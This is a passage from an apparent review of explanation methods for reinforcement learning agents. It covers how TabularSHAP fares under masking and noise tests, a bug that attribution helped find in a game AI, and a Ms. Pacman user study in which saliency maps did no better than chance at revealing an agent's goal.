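TabularSHAP is the best method by both masking measures and the worst in this table by the other three. Adding noise to the features it ranked as unimportant even changed the output more than adding noise to those it ranked as important. A method can do well under masking and badly under noise because masking changes an input a lot, while noise tests how the policy responds near the current state. Setting a feature to zero is also a meaningful change in Cart Pole, since zeros describe a centred cart at rest with the pole upright.

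Across the four numerical tasks, TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight masking comparisons. In the game Flappy Bird, the policy does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. There, with the other six methods, masking the features ranked important preserved the action more often than masking those ranked unimportant, which is the opposite of what a faithful ranking should produce. Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both signed value and absolute value and reported whichever gave the better score, so the results look somewhat better than an engineer should expect from a ranking rule chosen in advance.

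The TabularSHAP paper also describes a practical success at the game company NetEase. A computer-controlled fighter kept striking twice before using a special move, although skilled players use the move after one strike. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mainly to an input that marked the move as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a programming error that stopped the software from registering that the fighter was on the ground after a strike. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the faster combination. This is better evidence than agreement with intuition, because the explanation led to a specific fault and the repair changed the behaviour, but it is only one case, chosen by the method's inventors.

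### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

A faithful explanation may still mislead people about what the agent will do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for measuring how explanations change what people do, for example when they look for faults. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

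In their own study, they trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of the 100 participants saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to say which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers |
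|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The maps came from SARFA, a feature-attribution method that shows which parts of the input most affect the chosen action. Participants who saw them were right in 22.5% of 400 answers, which is within sampling error of guessing. For all four goals, the answer participants chose most often was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the agent would find important whatever they would when pursuing a goal. Participants were nearly as likely to be wrong when they felt confident as when they did not.

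The result does not show that SHAP would do equally badly. SARFA is a different method, the participants saw pictures instead of named quantities, and some said the instructions or explanations had confused them. The task also favoured the videos, because a goal becomes visible over many steps and an attribution explains only one step. But people who use SHAP charts to work out an agent's goal face the same difficulty.

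The 50 participants in the *ReShap* study did predict actions, but they worked from a decision tree, so neither study tests whether SHAP values help people predict a policy's actions. A direct test would show one group a decision with its SHAP values and another group the decision alone, then change one feature and ask both groups what the policy will do. One hard question could use the two shops that have identical SHAP values but different ordering rules.
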